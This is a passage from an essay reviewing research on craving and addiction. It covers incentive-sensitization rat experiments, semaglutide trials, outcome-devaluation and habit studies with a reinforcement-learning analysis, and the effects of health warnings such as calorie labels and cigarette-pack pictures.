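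The researchers then put a large block between the rats and the rod. All five stimulated rats tested climbed over it, about five times each per session, and received three or four shocks. The five controls crossed once at most and received no shocks. In another test, without the rod, rats could poke their noses into a hole to hear a sound that had accompanied their encounters with the rod. Stimulated rats poked at least three times as often for this sound as for one they had heard in their home cage. Rats normally work this way only for cues linked to rewards.

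Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment with more rats and investigated which neurons were responsible. They stimulated the central amygdala generally in 26 rats, and only neurons with the D1 dopamine receptor in 19. Both groups averaged about 14 shocks per session over three days, compared with fewer than two for the controls. Stimulating either of two other kinds of neuron, in groups of four and eight rats, produced no attraction.

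In this study, the generally stimulated rats climbed the barrier and then took a shock about 12 times per session, and the D1 rats about 10 times. The controls did so only 1.4 times on average, but they crossed nearly six times without touching the rod. The groups therefore differed less in their willingness to climb than in whether they then touched the rod. The cue tests were also less conclusive than in 2020. The D1 rats made 35 nose pokes on the day with the rod's sound and 17 on the day with the home-cage sound, but they divided their pokes between the hole that produced the sound and a hole that did nothing, so the sound may have excited them without their working specifically to hear it. They did spend more time in a chamber that smelled of the rod, about nine and a half minutes out of fifteen.

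The shock itself seems to have contributed to the rod's attraction, although another possible explanation is that the rats tolerated the shocks because the laser felt good. To test this explanation, the researchers let the rats switch on the laser without any shocks. In 2020, only 4 of the 19 rats from the shock-rod experiment did so consistently. In 2025, more than half did, but those that didn't still averaged about 14 shocks per session, against about 17 for the others. With only 11 such rats, the study could have missed a real difference. But the rats could also have triggered the laser without a shock by staying close to the rod and not touching it, and none did. A dummy rod that triggered the laser but gave no shocks did not attract them either. The shock may have mattered because the stimulation only amplifies motivation that something has already aroused.

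Warlow and colleagues doubt that the laser created the attraction by dulling the pain, since the rats still flinched, although they think this may have contributed in a few rats. When they paired the same stimulation with a tone that signalled an unavoidable foot shock, rats froze more at the tone.

The rats had evidently learned that the rod was dangerous. When Nguyen and Berridge switched off the laser on the fourth day, the generally stimulated rats took only three shocks on average and the D1 rats two. When they switched it back on the next day, both groups took about 11. What the rats had learned usually kept them away from the rod when the laser was off, but not when it was on.

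A rat's attraction to a rod that shocks it is close to an animal version of craving something despite known harm, although nobody can ask a rat what it believes. Warlow and colleagues point out that an animal can want something that hurts it without wanting to be hurt. Some rats seemed to hold a paw back from the rod briefly, as though they were drawn to the object but not to the shock. Similarly, a smoker wants the cigarette but not the lung disease.

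The experiments show that brain activity can keep an animal returning to something it has learned to avoid. They do not show that a learned desire outlasts whatever produced it, because the attraction mostly disappeared without the laser. In Robinson and Berridge's theory, a sensitized dopamine system has the same effect in people with addictions, which persists without a laser because the change in the brain is long-lasting.

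### How bodily state changes a cue's pull

Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the value of a cue changes only when the learner meets the cue and finds out what follows. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, argue that a cue's pull can also change at once, with no further learning. In simplified form, their model is:

pull of the cue = κ × V

V is the value the animal has learned to assign to the cue, and κ (kappa) is a positive number that depends on the current state of the animal's body and brain. When the animal is in the same state as during learning, κ is 1 and the pull equals V. Appetite or sensitization raises κ above 1, and satiety lowers it below 1. Each appetite has its own κ, so hunger mainly strengthens the pull of food cues, not drug cues.

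Multiplying by a positive number cannot make a repulsive cue attractive, so the model has a second version for such cases:

pull of the cue = V + log κ

If a cue for something nasty has a V of −1.3 and κ rises to 5, adding the natural logarithm of 5 (about 1.6) brings the pull to roughly +0.3, and the animal should now approach. Multiplying V by κ would instead have given −6.5, making the cue more repulsive. The learned value is still −1.3, so the animal has not forgotten that the thing was nasty, and the cue should repel it again when its body returns to normal.

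Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on salt. Rats learned that one tone came before a squirt of sugar solution into the mouth, another came before a solution they find disgusting, three times as salty as seawater, and a third came before neither. Meanwhile, the researchers recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region thought to carry signals for "wanting". These neurons fired strongly only at the sugar tone.

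The researchers then gave the rats drugs that depleted their sodium overnight. The rats had never lacked sodium before, and they tasted no salt until the test was over. When they heard the tones again, the salt tone made the neurons fire at least as strongly as the sugar tone did. Their response to the sugar tone had not increased, and the third tone still had little effect, so the rats had not simply become more excitable.

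Firing neurons are only indirect evidence of desire, but other experiments found a matching change in behaviour. Rats learned to associate a bitter or sour taste with intense salt, which they normally avoided. When the researchers then deprived them of sodium for the first time, the rats sought out and drank the bitter or sour liquid, even though it no longer contained salt and they had not tasted salt since the deprivation began.

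No new fact about salt or its cues caused these changes. The rats did rely on what they had already learned, since a tone that had never preceded salt did not become attractive. But they had no experience from which to learn that salt would now taste good. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that a salty solution normally reduces the activity of rats' dopamine neurons, but after sodium depletion it excites them even more than sugar does.

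Thirst seems to work similarly in people. Berridge describes an experiment in which participants saw happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Thirsty participants then poured and drank more of a fruit drink after happy faces and less after angry ones, although their reported mood had not changed. The faces had no such effect on people who weren't thirsty.

An animal that lacks sodium needs salt, so the change brought its desire into line with its need. In addiction, the same mechanism may move desire away from need. If sensitization keeps κ high for drug cues, a person could correctly remember that the drug was no longer much fun, correctly predict that it would be no better next time, and still feel a strong pull. New information might weaken that pull without weakening it enough. If κ is 4 and a new fact halves V from 1 to 0.5, the pull falls from 4 to 2, which is still twice what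 it would have been before sensitization, with κ and V both at 1.

Zhang and colleagues also tested sensitization directly by giving rats repeated large doses of amphetamine and waiting a month. Neurons in the ventral pallidum then fired more at a cue that came just before sugar, but not at an earlier cue that first signaled it. This suggests that sensitization had increased the later cue's pull rather than the rats' prediction of sugar. The evidence is weaker than that from the salt experiment because the rats received sugar during the tests and could have learned something new about it.

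### Whether the theory covers opioids

Most of the early evidence for incentive sensitization came from stimulants such as cocaine and amphetamine, and critics doubt that it applies to opioids such as heroin. Robinson and Berridge (2026) reply to these critics in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*

One objection to the theory comes from brain scans of people with heroin addiction. If drug cues trigger "wanting" through dopamine, as the theory holds, craving should be linked to dopamine release. Researchers have reported such a link for cocaine, but the critics found none in heroin users, and expecting heroin did not release dopamine. A dose of heroin also made the users euphoric without detectably increasing dopamine in the striatum. That result alone is not much of a problem, because in the theory, dopamine does not produce pleasure.

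Robinson and Berridge point out that the two negative studies came from one research group and tested long-term heroin users 24 hours after a dose of methadone, when tolerance may have hidden any sensitization. The scans are also insensitive, because dopamine may have to increase fivefold to change the signal by 10 per cent. Two other studies did find that opioids released dopamine, but their participants weren't addicted to opioids, so the results don't show that long-term use sensitizes the dopamine system.

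Opioid cues make many users crave the drug and increase activity in reward regions of the brain. The scans that show this activity measure changes in blood oxygen, not dopamine, so although it is reasonably clear that cues can produce strong craving, it is much less clear that a sensitized dopamine system is the reason.

### Craving and choice

Choice theorists such as the psychologist Gene Heyman object to the idea that addiction is compulsive at all. They argue that people with addictions choose to take drugs, much as they make other choices. They point out that most people who become addicted eventually quit, often without treatment, and that drug use responds to prices and rewards. In contingency management, for example, patients use drugs less when clinics give them vouchers or prizes for drug-free urine samples, which should not happen if nobody could resist a craving.

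Robinson and Berridge agree that many people who misuse drugs in their teens or twenties stop by their thirties or forties, and that only 25 to 40 per cent of those who try heroin become addicted. Their theory is about the minority whose urges persist, and they suggest that many of the people who quit never became strongly sensitized. This is plausible, but the explanation would be circular if researchers could identify sensitized people only by their failure to quit. To test it, researchers need to measure sensitization first and then see who relapses. Robinson and Berridge cite studies that begin to do this, in which stronger brain responses to drug cues predicted relapse.

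Both sides can also be right, because a craving may persist without being irresistible. Someone who gives up cocaine for a voucher has shown that she can act against her craving, but her clean urine sample does not show whether the craving has gone. If she later relapses, that does not show that she couldn't have resisted. Robinson and Berridge propose that addiction involves a "motivational compulsion", which a person may resist many times but which eventually prevails, as hunger does in someone who is starving. They deny that the urge sweeps people along like a strong wind, which is Aristotle's example of compulsion.

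A person can resist almost every urge to drink and still be likely to relapse. Suppose a man has ten urges a day and resists each one with a probability of 99 per cent. His chance of getting through 30 days without a drink is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Real urges vary in strength and are not independent, but the example shows why resisting on any one occasion is poor evidence that a person can abstain indefinitely. A choice theorist could accept this calculation and still regard every drink as a choice.

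In a meta-analysis that Robinson and Berridge cite, each one-unit increase in measures of craving and responses to cues was associated with more than double the odds of later drug use or relapse. But relapse can also occur without strong craving, and some researchers attribute it to habit.

Craving can depend on whether the drug will soon be available. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave cigarettes during most of a long flight, but start to crave them as it nears its end. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the aeroplane has become a signal that no cigarette is available. The attendants also know they can't smoke on board, and it is unclear from this observation whether that knowledge or the learned signal suppresses the craving. In either case, the craving changes with how soon they can smoke, while whatever they know about the harm of smoking stays the same throughout the flight.

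### Reducing craving with semaglutide

If craving depends partly on the state of the body and brain, a drug might reduce it without changing a person's beliefs. Semaglutide, a diabetes and obesity medicine that mimics a gut hormone, became a candidate after patients taking it reported less interest in alcohol. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 48 adults to weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. None of them was seeking treatment or trying to drink less.

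Participants who received semaglutide reported less craving than those on placebo, a medium-sized effect. They also drank less on the days they drank. But they drank on just as many days, and their average daily consumption over the whole period was not significantly lower. In a laboratory session near the end, participants could earn money by waiting up to 50 minutes before having their favourite drink. Semaglutide did not make them wait longer. Among those who went on to drink, the semaglutide group consumed less alcohol, but this result comes from only 25 people, because others chose not to drink or did not complete the session.

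Neither group knew which injection they were getting, so a difference in what they had heard about alcohol can't explain the results. None of them was trying to cut down, so their craving may not have conflicted with their own judgement. The trial shows that a drug can weaken a craving without an argument against it, but not that it can weaken one that has persisted despite such an argument.

Other trials have also had mixed results. The first trial of a drug in this class, exenatide, enrolled 127 patients, only 58 of whom completed it, according to *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)*. Singh and Das (2026) report in *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* that exenatide reduced the brain's response to pictures or other cues of alcohol but did not reduce heavy drinking overall. They also describe a 2026 trial of semaglutide in 108 people with alcohol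 use disorder and obesity, all of whom also received cognitive behavioural therapy. Heavy-drinking days fell by 41.1 per cent in those taking semaglutide, 13.7 percentage points more than in the placebo group.

A trial of semaglutide tablets, also from 2026, is more relevant to the theory because it measured craving in two ways. *GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder* lists a planned size of 135 people and a length of 24 weeks. According to Singh and Das, the tablets reduced craving in everyday life but did not significantly reduce craving produced by alcohol cues in the laboratory, which was the trial's main outcome. If semaglutide worked mainly by weakening the pull of cues, the laboratory test should have been a good way to detect that effect. However, laboratories may suppress craving because people don't associate them with drinking, as Robinson and Berridge argue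 about other studies.

Singh and Das suggest that semaglutide may dampen dopamine's response to alcohol, but they give equal weight to less direct explanations, such as weight loss, feeling full or nausea. Nausea would complicate the claim that the drug provides no information, because a woman who feels sick whenever she drinks has learned something new about drinking. She may also develop a taste aversion to alcohol, like the food aversions chemotherapy patients develop.

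No trial has yet shown that semaglutide's benefit lasts after people stop taking it. If the drug only lowers κ, craving should return when treatment ends, because V would be unchanged. Craving might return less strongly in people who drank during treatment and enjoyed it less than they used to, since they could have learned that alcohol was worth less to them.

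## Animals and people working for outcomes that have lost their value

In Robinson and Berridge's theory, a person may keep pursuing a drug she no longer enjoys because its cues still attract her. She might also do so out of habit, without wanting the drug at all. Psychologists test for habits with outcome devaluation. They train an animal or person to work for a reward, make the reward worthless, and see whether the work continues.

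### The test in rats

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food whether or not they pressed. They then injected the rats with lithium chloride, which causes illness, to give some an aversion to the food they had worked for and the others an aversion to the free food. When the rats were given the lever again, pressing it no longer produced food. The rats averse to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

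All the rats had learned an aversion, and later tests confirmed that it was about equally strong in both groups, so illness alone can't explain the difference. Withholding the food during the final test also mattered, because a rat that pressed the lever and received a pellet that now disgusted it could have learned on the spot not to press. Without pellets, to hold back it had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing produced this food and that this food had become unpleasant.

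Drummond and Niv (2024) contrast two older theories of what an animal should do in this test. Edward Thorndike held that reward strengthens a connection between a situation and a response. An animal that has only this connection does not know what the response produces, so it should keep pressing. Edward Tolman held that animals learn what their actions lead to, so they should press less once the food is worthless. Adams and Dickinson's result supports Tolman's theory.

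### The effect of long training

Adams reported in 1982 that rats with much more practice kept pressing the lever after the food had lost its value. But Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, describe two cases where long training does not have this effect. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods still adjust when a food's value changes. Rats also still adjust the movements closest to the reward, such as putting their heads into the food tray, although the evidence for this is thinner.

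Other factors matter besides the amount of practice. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, each trial began when the lever slid into the chamber. Rats trained this way adjusted to a change in the outcome's value after one session, but quickly stopped adjusting as training continued. In *Distinct recruitment of dorsomedial and dorsolateral striatum erodes with extended training*, rats as a group failed to adjust even early in training, though individuals varied.

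A rat that presses a lever for food it would refuse to eat seems to be acting against what it knows. When researchers disable part of the prefrontal cortex in heavily trained rats, the rats again press less for food that has lost its value. The procedure is very unlikely to have taught them anything about the food, so they presumably already knew it had become unpleasant, but this knowledge had not affected their pressing.

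It is less clear that any desire has persisted, because the rat no longer wants the food. It may have come to want to press the lever for the sake of pressing it, like Hubin's imaginary woman who came to want to turn taps. Nothing the rat has learned about the food would then contradict that desire. Or the sight of the lever may produce the movement without any desire. The rat goes on pressing in both cases, so we can't tell from the test which is true.

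### Whether a rat has to taste the food again

Even a rat with little training may keep pressing a lever for food after the food has been paired with illness. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe experiments that Balleine and Dickinson published in 1991. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session and then received lithium chloride, which causes illness, either immediately or after a delay too long to produce an aversion. In a later test without sugar, immediate illness reduced pressing only in rats that had tasted the sugar solution again before the test.

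Balleine and Dickinson call this incentive learning. The rats seem to have needed a second taste to find out that the sugar now disgusted them. If the illness had only taught them that sickness followed sugar, they should not have needed that taste.

Robert Rescorla obtained a different result in the 1990s. His rats pressed a lever for one reward and pulled a chain for another. After they became ill once following one of the rewards, they worked less for it, even though they had not tasted it again.

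Balleine and colleagues suspected that the results differed because of how close each action was to the reward. In the earlier experiments, rats had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the sugar, whereas Rescorla's rats had no panel to push. They therefore trained 16 rats to press a lever and then pull a chain, or the reverse. They made half the rats ill immediately after a session with sugar and the other half six hours later. When tested without sugar, the rats that had been made ill immediately performed the second action less often than the other rats did, but the first action just as often.

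In a second experiment, all 16 rats became ill immediately after the session. Half of them then tasted the sugar again, and they performed the first action less than the rats that had tasted only water. The extra taste made no difference to the second action. When the actions later produced sugar, rats with the aversion quickly cut back on both.

One explanation is that an action near the reward depends partly on cues associated with the reward, and that illness directly makes those cues less attractive. Actions further away depend on a separate estimate of the reward's value, which a rat updates by consuming the reward. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, a forum post, contrasts these results with those from rats that researchers had injected with chemicals to make them feel severely short of salt. Those rats rushed to a cue for salt without having to taste salt again first.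 The explanation would also help account for this difference, because the rats were approaching a cue rather than performing an earlier step in a sequence.

A rat that has been ill after drinking sugar may keep pressing a lever for it because it hasn't tasted sugar again. It isn't clearly ignoring a fact it knows, since it may not have discovered how sugar now tastes to it. Similarly, a patient who has avoided spiders since childhood doesn't know how she would now react to them, even if she knows about spiders themselves.

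### Attempts to train habits in people

Researchers can more easily confirm that people know a reward has lost its value, because they can ask them. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, reported that long training produces habits in people as it does in rats. Participants in a brain scanner pressed buttons to earn chocolates and corn chips, each paired with a different abstract pattern on the screen. One group practised for 16 minutes on one day, and the other practised six times as long over three days.

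The participants then ate one of the snacks until they no longer found it pleasant, and had three more minutes with the buttons, during which no snacks appeared. The 16 people with one day of practice pressed less for the snack they were tired of. The 15 with three days of practice kept pressing about as much for it as for the other snack.

de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, then reported five experiments, with 304 people in all, in which longer training did not produce stronger habits.

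In the first experiment, 74 students learned to press a pedal with the left or right foot to prevent a shock to the wrist on that side. Some practised twice on each side and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the students that this wrist would receive no more shocks. The share of trials on which students pressed the pedal fell by an average of 74 percentage points on that side and 2 on the other. More practice did not significantly change how well they adjusted. An experiment with loud noises gave similar results, although its evidence about the effect of practice was inconclusive.

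The students still pressed the pedal occasionally to prevent shocks from the disconnected electrode, but not necessarily out of habit. When asked how confident they had been that this side was safe, their ratings averaged about 85 out of 100. Pressing a pedal takes almost no effort, so even a little doubt would be a good reason to do it.

In the third experiment, 43 people earned pictures of coins, and those who collected the most won cinema vouchers. The experimenters then announced a "stock market crash" that made some of the coins count against them. People avoided responding for these coins about equally well whether they had practised 32 or 160 times.

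The last two experiments repeated Tricomi's procedure in New York and Amsterdam, without the scanner. In New York, people in the three-day group pressed about 8,600 times on average during training, and those in the one-day group about 1,900 times. In both cities, people pressed less for the unwanted snack, and the three-day group cut back as much as the one-day group. The data were almost four times as likely if extra practice made no difference than if it did, which is moderate evidence that it made none.

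Both groups still pressed a fair amount for a snack they had just eaten their fill of. But when the Amsterdam researchers told participants to respond only for the snack they preferred, participants pressed about 22 times out of 27 for that snack and fewer than three times for the other. Much of the earlier pressing may therefore have come from people who could have stopped but saw no reason to.

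de Wit and colleagues also noticed a difference in the instructions. Their participants heard every day that they need not press for a snack they did not want. Tricomi's participants heard it only on the first day, so the one-day group had heard it just before the test and the three-day group two days earlier. Tricomi's result might therefore reflect how recently people had received the instruction, not how much they had practised. Another possibility is that a noisy, stressful scanner makes people rely more on habit.

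Later researchers have also struggled to produce habits in the laboratory. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used a test in which responding prevents the reward, and this did not reveal habits either. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that some apparent habits may be purposeful actions, because the reward had not lost enough of its value. Someone who would still enjoy a few more chocolates has a reason to press for them. *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching* (2026) measured how much longer people take to respond when they have to change a practised response. This delay could reveal a habit even in someone who still makes the right choice.

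These results don't mean that people lack habits. Three days is short compared with the average of 66 days that people in one diary study took to form a new habit. de Wit and colleagues also describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more stale popcorn there than people without the habit. In a meeting room, the strength of the habit made no difference to how much they ate.

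Cues can also influence choices without long training. De Wit and colleagues describe another kind of experiment, in which people could press one key for popcorn and another for chocolates. They tended to choose popcorn when they saw a cue that had previously accompanied it, even after popcorn had lost its value. Without the cue, the same people chose according to what they currently wanted. These results are better evidence than the overtraining experiments that a learned tendency can persist after a reward becomes worthless, and they link this persistence to cues.

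### Stored values and planning

Daw and colleagues explain the results in rats with two methods of choice from reinforcement learning, the study of how an animal or computer program can learn to act from reward. A model-based chooser represents what each action leads to, and calculates the action's value from what its possible consequences are worth now. A model-free chooser stores a single number for each action, based on the rewards that followed it in the past, and keeps no record of which reward the number came from.

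Suppose a rat has pressed a lever many times for food it values at 10, and that it values resting at 1. The food then makes the rat ill, and after tasting it again, the rat values it at −5. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity we assume the rat always takes the action with the higher value.

If the rat is model-based and every press produces food, it calculates:

value of pressing = 1 × (−5) = −5

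Resting is better, so the rat stops without pressing once.

If the rat is model-free, its stored value for pressing is still 10. Eating the food from a bowl has not changed this, because the stored value changes only when the rat presses and experiences the result. It changes as V does in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with the reward received in place of λ.

With a learning rate of 0.2, the first press that produces the unpleasant food lowers the value to 7:

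10 + 0.2 × (−5 − 10) = 7

The next four presses lower it to 4.6, 2.68, 1.14 and −0.08. The value after the fourth press, 1.14, is still slightly above that of resting, so the rat presses a fifth time before it stops.

In the devaluation test, however, no food comes, so each press reduces the stored value to 80 per cent of what it was. The value is about 1.07 after ten presses and 0.86 after eleven, so the rat stops after the eleventh. A model-free rat that still loved the food would also stop after eleven presses, because it too would receive nothing. The aversion therefore doesn't change the number of presses, a pattern researchers call a habit.

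Planning seems better in this example, but following a long series of consequences takes time and memory, and errors accumulate at each step. Looking up a stored value is easy, but building a reliable one requires a lot of experience. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain estimates how uncertain each method's answer is and uses the more certain one. In their simulations, planning gave the more certain answers early in training. With long practice, stored values became more certain for pressing the lever, which is two steps from the food, but not for reaching into the tray. When there were two actions and two foods, the simulated animals had less experience of each, so planning remained more certain even for the lever.

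The theory also gives a different reason why rats may have to taste the food again. Daw and colleagues suggest that the taste makes the planning system more certain of a value it has already worked out, so that this value guides behavior instead of the stored one. If so, rats with a disabled habit system should not need the second taste. Balleine and Dickinson's account implies that they still would, so testing such rats could distinguish the two accounts.

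The theory accounts for a lot of the evidence from rats, but it fits people less well. De Wit and colleagues cite three studies that used a separate task to estimate how much each person relied on the two methods. People who relied more on planning adjusted better when a reward lost its value, but reliance on model-free learning was unrelated to how well people adjusted. So when people keep working for a worthless reward, the cause may be weak planning more than strong stored values. De Wit and colleagues favour this explanation for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who also adjust poorly in such tests.

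### What planning leaves unchanged

A model-based chooser responds immediately to new information about the results of its actions, but it does not set the value of those results. In the example, illness and a second taste produced the value of −5, and the calculation only applied that value to pressing.

Suppose instead that the food is still worth 10, but the rat learns that pressing the lever now also brings a shock worth −12. Pressing is then worth 10 − 12 = −2, so a model-based rat stops. If it then learns that a second lever produces the same food without a shock, it will press that one. The new facts change whether and how the rat pursues the food, but not how much it values the food.

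The announcements in de Wit's experiments had similar effects. People stopped collecting certain coins when they heard that the coins would count against them, but they had wanted the coins only to win cinema vouchers. They also stopped pressing a pedal that no longer prevented a shock, though they presumably disliked shocks as much as before. The information removed the instrumental desires but not the final desires behind them. To make the snacks less desirable, the researchers fed people until they had had enough.

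In this model, planning starts from a person's final desires, meaning what they value for its own sake. This doesn't prove that facts can't change those desires. Luck and Lipp's students seem to have come to like a man better when they heard about his charity work. But if Brandt is right that reflecting on facts weakens mistaken final desires, it must do so by some process other than planning.

Planning can also preserve a desire that began as instrumental. Daw and colleagues suggest that brains may plan as computer programs often do, by looking only a few steps ahead and using a stored value for whatever lies beyond. Suppose that pressing a lever produces a token, which a rat can exchange for food. The token acquired a stored value of 10 when the food was good, but the food is now worth −5. If the rat looks ahead only as far as the token, it will press the lever, and it may find clever new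 ways to get tokens, even though it will not eat the food. If it looks one step further, to the food itself, it will stop.

Looking further ahead corrects the value the rat places on the token because the rat wanted tokens only for the food. If it wanted tokens for their own sake, knowing what they could buy would give it no reason to stop collecting them.

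## Health information about smoking, eating and drinking

In most of the devaluation experiments, the reward itself lost its value. Health information rarely has this effect. A smoker who learns that cigarettes cause cancer may enjoy the next one as much as the last. She is more like the rat that got a shock as well as food when it pressed the lever, except that the harm to her may be decades away.

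Information alone seems to change behaviour very little. *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) compared meta-analyses of interventions on health, environmental and other behaviour. Among interventions aimed at individuals, teaching people facts had the smallest effect, which the reviewers call negligible, and trying to change habits directly had the largest. One possible reason is that the facts had little to do with why people behaved as they did. Someone who drinks because her friends do may not drink less after a lesson on what alcohol does to the body.

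### From a message to a habit

A warning can end a habit only if a person notices it, believes it, decides to change and then acts. Its effect can shrink at each step.

Many messages hardly change what people believe. The meta-analysis *Do interventions containing risk messages increase risk appraisal* found that messages about the risks of going unvaccinated raised people's sense of risk by only 0.16 of a standard deviation. Their effect on the intention to get vaccinated was similar in size (0.14) but not statistically significant. *Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions* describes a meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues, which found that intentions and behaviour both changed a little in experiments that did make people feel more at risk. They changed more when people also became more confident that they could do something about the risk.

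The last step, from intention to action, has the best evidence. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intention to do something, then measured whether they did it. Intentions rose by 0.66 of a standard deviation and behaviour changed by 0.36. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75 per cent of the comparison group on intention, but only about 64 per cent on behaviour. The review included only experiments that had strengthened intentions, by whatever means, so a typical leaflet would probably have less effect.

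Ten years later, Sheeran and Webb (2016) reviewed the reasons for this loss in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*. They attribute most of it to people who intend to change and don't. Some forget. In one experiment, 8 per cent of healthy young adults forgot to carry out an intended action after a delay of five seconds, and 24 per cent forgot when something else divided their attention. Others act from habit in familiar places, make a plan after dinner without allowing for how hungry they will be the next day, or talk themselves into making an exception.

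Only some of these failures to act on intentions involve a persistent desire. A dieter who eats cake because she craves it has one, but a patient who forgets her pills probably has no desire to skip them. The gap between intention and behaviour therefore doesn't measure how often people's desires persist despite what they know.

### Calorie labels and genetic tests

Calorie labels give people a fact at the moment they choose what to eat or drink. Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2025) combined 16 randomised studies with 9,850 participants in their Cochrane review, *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol*. Labels reduced the calories people selected by 0.06 of a standard deviation (95 per cent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.08). In a 600-calorie meal, this is 11 calories, or about two almonds (Cochrane, *Calorie labelling leads to modest reductions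 in selection and consumption*). People may also have eaten about 35 fewer calories, but this estimate is much less certain because most of the studies that measured eating were short laboratory experiments.

The average reduction of 11 calories could come from one diner in ten choosing a dish with 110 fewer calories while the rest ignored the labels. Those who ignored the labels may not have wanted to eat less, in which case the calorie counts gave them no reason to choose differently. Even a diner who switched from a burger to a salad may still have wanted the burger. The studies counted calories and did not establish what people wanted to eat.

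People can also believe a warning in general but think it does not apply to them. A personal estimate of risk from a DNA test should make that harder. In *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour*, Hollands, French and colleagues (2016) reviewed 18 trials of such estimates. Smokers who received one were no more likely to quit (odds ratio 0.92, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.63 to 1.35, where 1 means no difference), and physical activity did not increase. Diets improved by 0.12 of a standard deviation, which just missed statistical significance. The estimates also had no effect on people's motivation to change, so they seem to have failed before the step from intention to action.

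In several of the trials, the comparison group also learned something about their own risk, for instance from their family history or the carbon monoxide in their breath, so those trials tested only what the DNA result added. Some participants received good news, which gave them less reason to change, although Hollands and colleagues found no clear evidence that bad news had more effect. They rated most of the evidence as low quality, and the confidence interval for smoking includes a worthwhile benefit.

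### Pictures on cigarette packs

Pictorial warnings come close to the procedure Brandt recommended. They present a fact vividly each time a smoker reaches for a cigarette. Someone who smokes 11 cigarettes a day could see the picture about a thousand times in three months.

*Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of roughly this kind with 357 daily smokers in San Diego who were not ready to quit. For three months, the smokers bought their cigarettes from the researchers' website. One group received ordinary American packs. Another received packs with Australian warning pictures of a gangrenous foot, a newborn baby and throat cancer. A third received olive packs without pictures or branding. The researchers texted the smokers at random times each day to ask whether their last cigarette was satisfying,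 tasted good and relieved their craving.

Over the first two months, smokers with the pictures came to rate their cigarettes lower on these questions than those with ordinary packs. Strong and colleagues put the difference at 0.46 standard deviations. They also give the final gap as 0.07, apparently on the four-point scale, which would be a small change in how much people enjoyed smoking. The plain packs made no difference, so the effect probably came from the pictures rather than the loss of branding. Smokers with the pictures also thought about quitting more often.

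But the group with the pictures smoked about as much as the others. All three groups cut down by about two cigarettes a day, and the group with the pictures cut down by 0.2 more than the group with ordinary packs (95 per cent confidence interval from 1.8 more to 1.3 less). Saliva tests for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, showed no difference either. Some participants saw the pictures less often than the researchers intended, since only about 60 per cent of those with specially made packs got more than half their cigarettes from them.

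An earlier and much larger trial did find an effect on smoking. In *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016) put either picture warnings or text-only warnings on the packs of more than 2,000 smokers for four weeks. UNC Gillings School's *Pictures speak louder than words* reports that 40 per cent of those with pictures tried to quit, compared with 34 per cent of those with text. By the end, 5.7 per cent of the picture group and 3.8 per cent of the text group had stopped for at least a week. So for every hundred smokers, the pictures led about six more to try to quit but only about two more to stop for at least a week, and some of those may have started again later.

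The two trials do not necessarily conflict. By the end of the San Diego trial, only 16 people across all three groups combined had gone a month without smoking, so the trial could not have detected a difference of two percentage points. Its participants had also said they were not ready to quit. National data are also mixed. Strong and colleagues cite a Canadian analysis that linked pictorial warnings to less smoking and an analysis of 60 countries that found no such link.

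If the pictures did help people quit, they probably didn't do so by informing them. In *Understanding Why Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Quit Attempts* (2018), Brewer's team investigated what had changed in the smokers who saw them. The pictures drew more attention, stronger reactions and more conversation, but they changed almost no measure of belief or attitude, according to the review *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*. The university's summary, *Picture warnings on cigarette packs change behavior because they are upsetting*, attributes the effect to the pictures being upsetting and easy to remember. Hubin's diner similarly lost his appetite for tripe by thinking about where it comes from. A smoker may enjoy a cigarette less after looking at a picture of a gangrenous foot, even if the picture taught her nothing new.

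### Alcohol warnings and mass-media campaigns

There is less evidence about warnings on alcohol. *Impact of health warning labels on selection and consumption of food* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 14 randomised trials of warnings on food and drink, three of them on alcohol. Eleven of the 14 measured what people selected, often in hypothetical choices, and one measured what they consumed. A later trial in an online shop, *Impact of health warning labels and calorie labels on selection and purchasing* (Clarke, Ferrar and colleagues), found no evidence that health warnings reduced how much alcohol people selected or bought.

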